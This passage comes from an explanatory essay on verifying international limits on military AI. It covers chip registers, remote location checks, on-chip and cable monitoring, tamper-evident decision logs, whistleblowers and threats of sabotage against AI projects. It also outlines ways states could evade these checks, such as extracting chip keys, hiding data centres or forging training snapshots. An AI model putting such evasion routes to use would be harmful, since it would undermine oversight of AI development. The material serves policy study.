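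Trump called Anthropic "radical left", and Hegseth said that its position was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". This nationalist language makes a limit on the state's power look like disloyalty to the country, and so makes it harder for the next company to refuse. Officials still dealt with Anthropic when they needed to. In April, while the government was defending the exclusion in court, White House officials met Amodei to discuss a new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

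### Checks in China and Russia, and what a rival can learn

Chinese companies have no comparable way to refuse. A 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party also controls the courts, so a company would have little hope of winning a case against the armed forces. Its managers might still delay or argue in private, but outsiders would seldom hear of it.

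In Russia, at least one supplier refused a government request. Pavel Durov, the founder of the social network VK, said the security service asked him in December 2013 for the personal data of people organising protests in Ukraine. He said no, and within months he had lost his post and left the country. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its owners and its other customers, and won one of its two cases.

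These American checks should do little to reassure China. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and its terms already allowed intelligence work and cyberattacks against foreigners. Its limit on autonomous warfare could have protected Chinese forces, but the Pentagon replaced Anthropic and went on to plan its Autonomous Warfare Command. By Kydd's standard, a costly refusal is evidence about whoever bears the cost, and here that was Anthropic rather than the government. A Chinese planner following the case would mainly learn that the American government fought hard to avoid a written limit.

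If American companies and courts can hold back the Pentagon but nobody can hold back the Chinese army, American officials could also conclude that an agreement between the two countries might restrain only the American side. In the earlier payoff table, the side that restrains itself alone gets 0. Domestic checks can therefore make a government more trustworthy but also less willing to make promises to a rival without such checks.

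The openness of American courts does help a rival in one way. Lin's case put Michael's memo and months of his emails with Amodei on the public record, where Chinese officials can read them. American officials have no similar record of what the Chinese army asks of its suppliers.

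## What inspectors could and could not check

Chinese officials can learn from court records what the Pentagon asked of a supplier, but not what the software in an American drone does. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit such weapons, each would need *verification*, a way to check that the other was complying.

Suppose nations agreed that a person must approve every drone attack. An inspector who opens a drone finds a camera, a radio and a small computer. A drone that waits for approval can have the same parts as one that doesn't, and the only difference may be a software setting. Even if the inspector finds that the drone is set to wait, the owner can change the setting after she leaves. The owner also has good reason to keep her from examining the software, because it would show an enemy what the drone looks for and how to fool it.

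The INF treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers try to predict what a model will do by studying its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

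*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies, from early firearms to satellites, by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and businesses use them. Civilian nuclear work is hard to distinguish from military work because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so a visit to the plant reveals little about the rest of the army, and many states have accepted such visits. Modern drones and cyber weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and are also widely used, so an inspector would have to look closely and would see a great deal unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". They found almost no arms control in it and expect AI to fall into it too.

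The pattern depends on their own classification of a small number of cases. Governments may have avoided limits on drones and cyber weapons simply because they wanted to use them. But their explanation fits the drone example well.

### Secrets that inspections give away

A government may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing forbidden to hide. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive searches for banned weapons, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it. Iraq's refusals prolonged suspicion and contributed to the war of 2003.

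In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement has to meet two conditions. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that it is not worthwhile. They must also not reveal so much else that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or to arm more effectively than keep the agreement. Suppose a rival needs a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, but any chance above 30 per cent requires visits to bases that would expose weaknesses and invite an attack. No level of inspection then satisfies both countries, even if both would prefer to stop arming.

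The model implies that the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, a state would see its rival's cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in older negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. In the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the two governments accepted inspectors only when they thought the visits would reveal few secrets.

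The trade-off between inspection and secrecy looks severe for AI. A visit to a data centre might expose a model's *weights*, the numbers it has learned in training, and a rival that copied them would have the model. A visit to a command post would show how an army finds its targets. Even with full access during visits, monitoring would be imperfect if an army can change its software between them.

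### How often an inspector must catch a cheat

Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating. In the earlier example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a rival always noticed a breach. Let *q* be the chance that the rival notices in any one year, and let *d* be the value a state puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Let *T* be the payoff for cheating unseen, *R* the payoff for mutual restraint and *P* the payoff for mutual building.

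A year of cheating gains the state *T* − *R*. With probability *q* the rival notices and builds from then on, which costs the cheater *R* − *P* in every later year. Those later losses add up to *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*) in today's terms. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating if *q* times that sum is no smaller than the gain, or

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*) / (*d*(*R* − *P*))

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 4 and 2, cheating gains one point. For a patient state with *d* = 0.9, getting caught leads to later losses worth 18 points, so a detection chance of one in 18, or about 0.06, is enough to deter it. For an impatient state with *d* = 0.5, those losses are worth only 2 points, so the chance has to be 0.5. A government that expects a war next year, or doubts it will stay in power, may be very impatient.

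The result fails if cheating brings a lasting lead before anyone finds out. The formula assumes that the rival can catch up and push the cheater back to 2 points a year. Suppose instead that a secret programme that goes unnoticed for one year gives its owner a permanent lead worth 5 points a year. The patient state will then cheat unless the chance of detection in that year is at least 0.37. If the programme needs three years to secure the lead, a chance of about 0.16 in each year is enough to deter the state. But if the cheater would still get 4 points a year after its rival found out, even certain discovery at the end of the first year would not deter it.

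An army that secretly lets its drones attack without approval gains little lasting advantage, because its enemy can change its own software just as quickly. Even a low chance of detection might therefore be enough to deter it, but the actual chance may be close to zero. Secretly training a model far ahead of any other could bring a lasting lead, but the training would be much easier to detect.

### Finding the chips

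Most research on verification concerns the training of the largest AI models, because this training requires thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count the chips. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions: whether the state told the truth about what its declared chips did, whether that work was allowed, whether those chips did anything else, and whether the state has chips it has not declared. A sensible state that wants to cheat will look for the question inspectors are worst at answering, so excellent monitoring of known data centres is worth little if the state can hide another one.

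The simplest way to look for undeclared chips is to keep a register. Owners would report every advanced chip and its location, and inspectors would visit data centres to count a random sample and install cameras. New chips could go on the register as they left the factory. But factories had already sold millions of chips by the time of Scher and Thiergart's report, and a state could keep some of those off the register. Later reviews of hardware-level governance agree that visits are feasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

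Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. A state could defeat the check by extracting the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity, putting the key in another device near the server, and moving the real chip elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still describes the method as novel, but much less invasive than a visit, and suggests that governments could try such checks on exported chips before a treaty depends on them.

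Satellites can photograph a data centre during construction, and infrared cameras can detect the steady heat of a working one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. By their figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide on a public grid. But 5,000 would draw only about 6.5 megawatts, and the world already had roughly 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. To avoid detection, a state could build its own power plant, put the site underground or spread the chips over many small sites, and developers are getting better at training one model across several places.

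### Finding out what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three that use technology and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions.

One layer uses security features inside the chips. One of these, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then record every program the chip runs and sign the record with the chip's secret key. This would give inspectors the clearest view of the chip's work, but only if nobody could tamper with these features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of a certified Intel component, and a government could put far more effort into an attack. China and the United States would also hesitate to rely on reports from chips designed by the other. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000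 each would cost $120 billion.

The second layer puts the monitoring outside the chips. Devices on the cables would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors would compare it with what the owner said the chips were doing. Both countries could agree on a simple, public design and take some of the devices apart to check that they were not being used to spy. An owner might defeat the monitoring by encrypting or disguising the traffic, and the most thorough versions require new hardware next to each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement that records traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world. Inspectors would still have to interpret this raw evidence to work out how the chips were used.

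The third layer combines sensors with repeat calculations. During training, the owner would regularly save snapshots of the model, along with the data and code. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of training at random and rerun each from its starting snapshot to check whether the recorded work led to the next one. They would do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. A random sample can expose widespread cheating without inspectors having to check everything, as with the warhead counts under New START.

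Sensors would show whether the chips had done more work than the owner declared. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days over 100 days. If inspectors confirm 900,000 of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough to run every chip on something else for ten days. Power meters could show whether the chips had been idle during the missing time. But the measurements are imprecise, and some ordinary training repeats calculations to save memory, so a dishonest owner could try to pass off undeclared work as recalculation. The owner might also forge the snapshots, and researchers don't yet have complete tests for forgery.

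Scher and Thiergart favour another method, limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a group of about 128 can answer users' questions without much contact with other groups. Without seeing any code, inspectors could check that only slow connections joined the groups. This would work until developers found ways to train large models over slow connections, as many are trying to do.

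Software could also try to recognise forbidden work, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users might disguise it. The same paper notes that no check on monitored chips can rule out research in a secret data centre.

### People who talk

The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews and spies. They can reveal almost any kind of violation, including ones no sensor would detect. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. A government would therefore keep its secret team small and loyal, as the Soviet Union did at Vector.

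An agreement could improve those chances by giving staff regular private meetings with inspectors, rewards for true reports and a promise of asylum. Inspectors could also interview staff in a neutral country about a narrow list of subjects and compare their answers. But staff can rehearse a lie, and those with family still at home may be too frightened to speak. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering work, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

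Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, and they probably offer the best chance of finding a hidden data centre. Inspectors could follow up their tips, as visitors to Russia's germ laboratories followed up tips from defectors. But an agency may be reluctant to reveal its evidence, and third countries may not believe its claims.

### How soon any of this could work

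The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to design and introduce.

| Method | What it could detect | How a state might evade it | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register and visits | Missing or extra chips at known sites | Leave chips off the register | Under 1 year |
| Location checks | Chips that have moved | Extract a chip's secret key | 2–4 years |
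| Satellites | Large new data centres | Use small or underground sites | Under 1 year |
| Security inside chips | Forbidden programs | Exploit a design flaw | 3–5 years |
| Monitors attached to chips | Traffic that does not match declared work | Disguise or encrypt it | 2–5 years |
| Repeating part of the training | False records | Forge convincing snapshots | 1–5 years |
| Slow connections between groups | Fast links that large training needs | Train with less communication | Under 1 year |
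| Whistleblowers and interviews | Most violations | Use a small, loyal team | Under 1 year |

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of these methods, considers only whether the methods are technically possible and leaves aside the legal, commercial and political obstacles.

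Baker and colleagues conclude that states could get some assurance from staff fairly quickly, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. That research has had little funding. They count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading family of monitoring devices, with perhaps $2 million to $10 million more to follow for related work. The Pentagon's request for its autonomous warfare group was thousands of times larger.

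Even a good verification system would become less effective over time, because a forbidden project becomes easier to hide as chips improve and developers need fewer of them to train a model of a given ability. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences against the newest models, and do not expect it to keep a capability out of reach for ever.

### Weapons already in use

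Inspectors would learn little about drones by counting chips. Suppose a team can train software to recognise tanks with 50 chips in a week. That is 350 chip-days, or 0.035 per cent of the million chip-days in the earlier example, which is too little for a power meter to detect. Baker and colleagues accept that small projects may be enough for many narrow military uses, and Scher and Thiergart leave autonomous weapons to other researchers. A register of data-centre chips would also leave out the cheap computers inside the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia.

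An army could instead keep *tamper-evident logs* of human decisions. Whenever an officer approved an attack, the system would record the time, what she saw and what she decided. It would then calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from that record and the previous record's fingerprint. Changing an old record would change every later fingerprint. If the army gave the latest fingerprint to a neutral body each evening, it could not secretly rewrite that day's records, and the neutral body would learn nothing about the attacks. After a disputed strike, investigators could ask to see the relevant records and check them against the fingerprint.

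This would reduce the conflict between openness and security, because the army would reveal a few old decisions and keep its current methods secret. Such logs could also have helped settle the argument over Lavender, because the recorded times would show whether officers approved hundreds of targets at 20-second intervals.

But the log would prove only that nobody had changed the record later. The software could enter an approval that no person had given. An officer could also wait two minutes and then press the button without examining anything. Or the army could use a second control system that kept no log, and investigators would notice only if they linked a strike to that army and found no record of it. If a neutral body chose which records to open, the army could not show only the flattering ones, but few armies would agree to that during a war.

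A drone that selects its own target after launch poses a further problem for inspectors, because the control station's log would end at launch and any record on board would usually be destroyed in the explosion or captured by the enemy. The log could still show what area and time limits the commander had set, which would help inspectors check compliance with limits like those in the September text from Geneva.

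Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict uses of a technology that others can observe, rather than who may possess it. Rules on how close an uncrewed boat may come to a foreign ship would fit this approach. So would a ban on attack drones that cannot communicate with an operator, since the enemy could look for an antenna or a cable in the wreckage, though finding an antenna would not prove that anyone had used it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that rules on behaviour let other states respond only after the harm is done.

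### Surveillance inside a country

Foreign inspectors have even less chance of checking domestic surveillance. Face-matching software runs on modest computers, and a government that let foreigners examine its police databases would expose its informers and investigations as well as any abuses. Outsiders can count cameras and read purchasing contracts, as Beraja and colleagues did in China. They can learn from these what equipment the police have, but seldom whom the police are watching.

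Domestic auditors could do better. For every search of a face database, the police could record the officer's name, the reason and the court order number, and protect the records with the same kind of fingerprints. An auditor could then pick searches at random and ask a judge whether the orders were real. Confidential computing might let the auditor's program examine all the records and report only how many lacked an order. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this technique for testing AI models, though they doubt that present chips would withstand a capable attacker.

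An agency could still search a copy of the database that the auditor didn't know about. The auditor also needs legal protection and a court willing to act on the findings. Such an audit system could strengthen the limits German judges have placed on police software, but it would do nothing in Xinjiang, where no independent court could enforce it.

### Threatening sabotage instead

If states cannot check each other's promises, they might instead threaten to sabotage any dangerous AI project they discover. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 as *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a name modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fujimoto and Benz summarise it as a system in which rivals preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They could begin with hacking that quietly spoils a training run and, if that failed,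 fire missiles at data centres.

The threat of sabotage requires no honour and no treaty, and it addresses the weakness in the detection formula. A rival that discovers cheating too late to catch up by building could still remove the cheater's lead by destroying the project. Sabotage would also make getting caught worse for the cheater. If a caught cheater gets 0 points a year instead of 2, the detection chance needed to deter the impatient state falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

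Sabotage still depends on detection, because a government has to find the right data centre and judge how close the project is to success. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone would see, whereas the threat of sabotage requires a state to strike first based on an estimate. Waiting for certainty could give the project time to finish, but acting on weak evidence could mean attacking a company that was training a medical model.

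The attack might also fail. Hackers might delay a project by only a few weeks, and a developer can keep copies of a model in many places. Fearon's doubts about a disarming nuclear strike apply here too, because the defender can disperse and hide what it values. The threat of attack encourages it to do so, which would make data centres harder for inspectors to find.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country, so the threat may not be believable, and carrying it out could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Even preparing for sabotage would worsen the security dilemma. Each state would have to break into the other's computer networks in peacetime, and the victim could not easily tell whether the intruders meant to stop one training run or shut down its power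 grid.

Supporters can answer that powerful states will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to discuss in advance what would provoke it and to build data centres away from cities. The threat of sabotage could even make inspections more attractive, since a government that let inspectors in would give its rival less reason to attack. This is a sensible argument for discussing the threat, but a poor one for relying on it to keep the peace. The threat also applies only to large projects, because no country can sabotage every cheap computer that might go into a drone, and none would risk a war over another country's street cameras.
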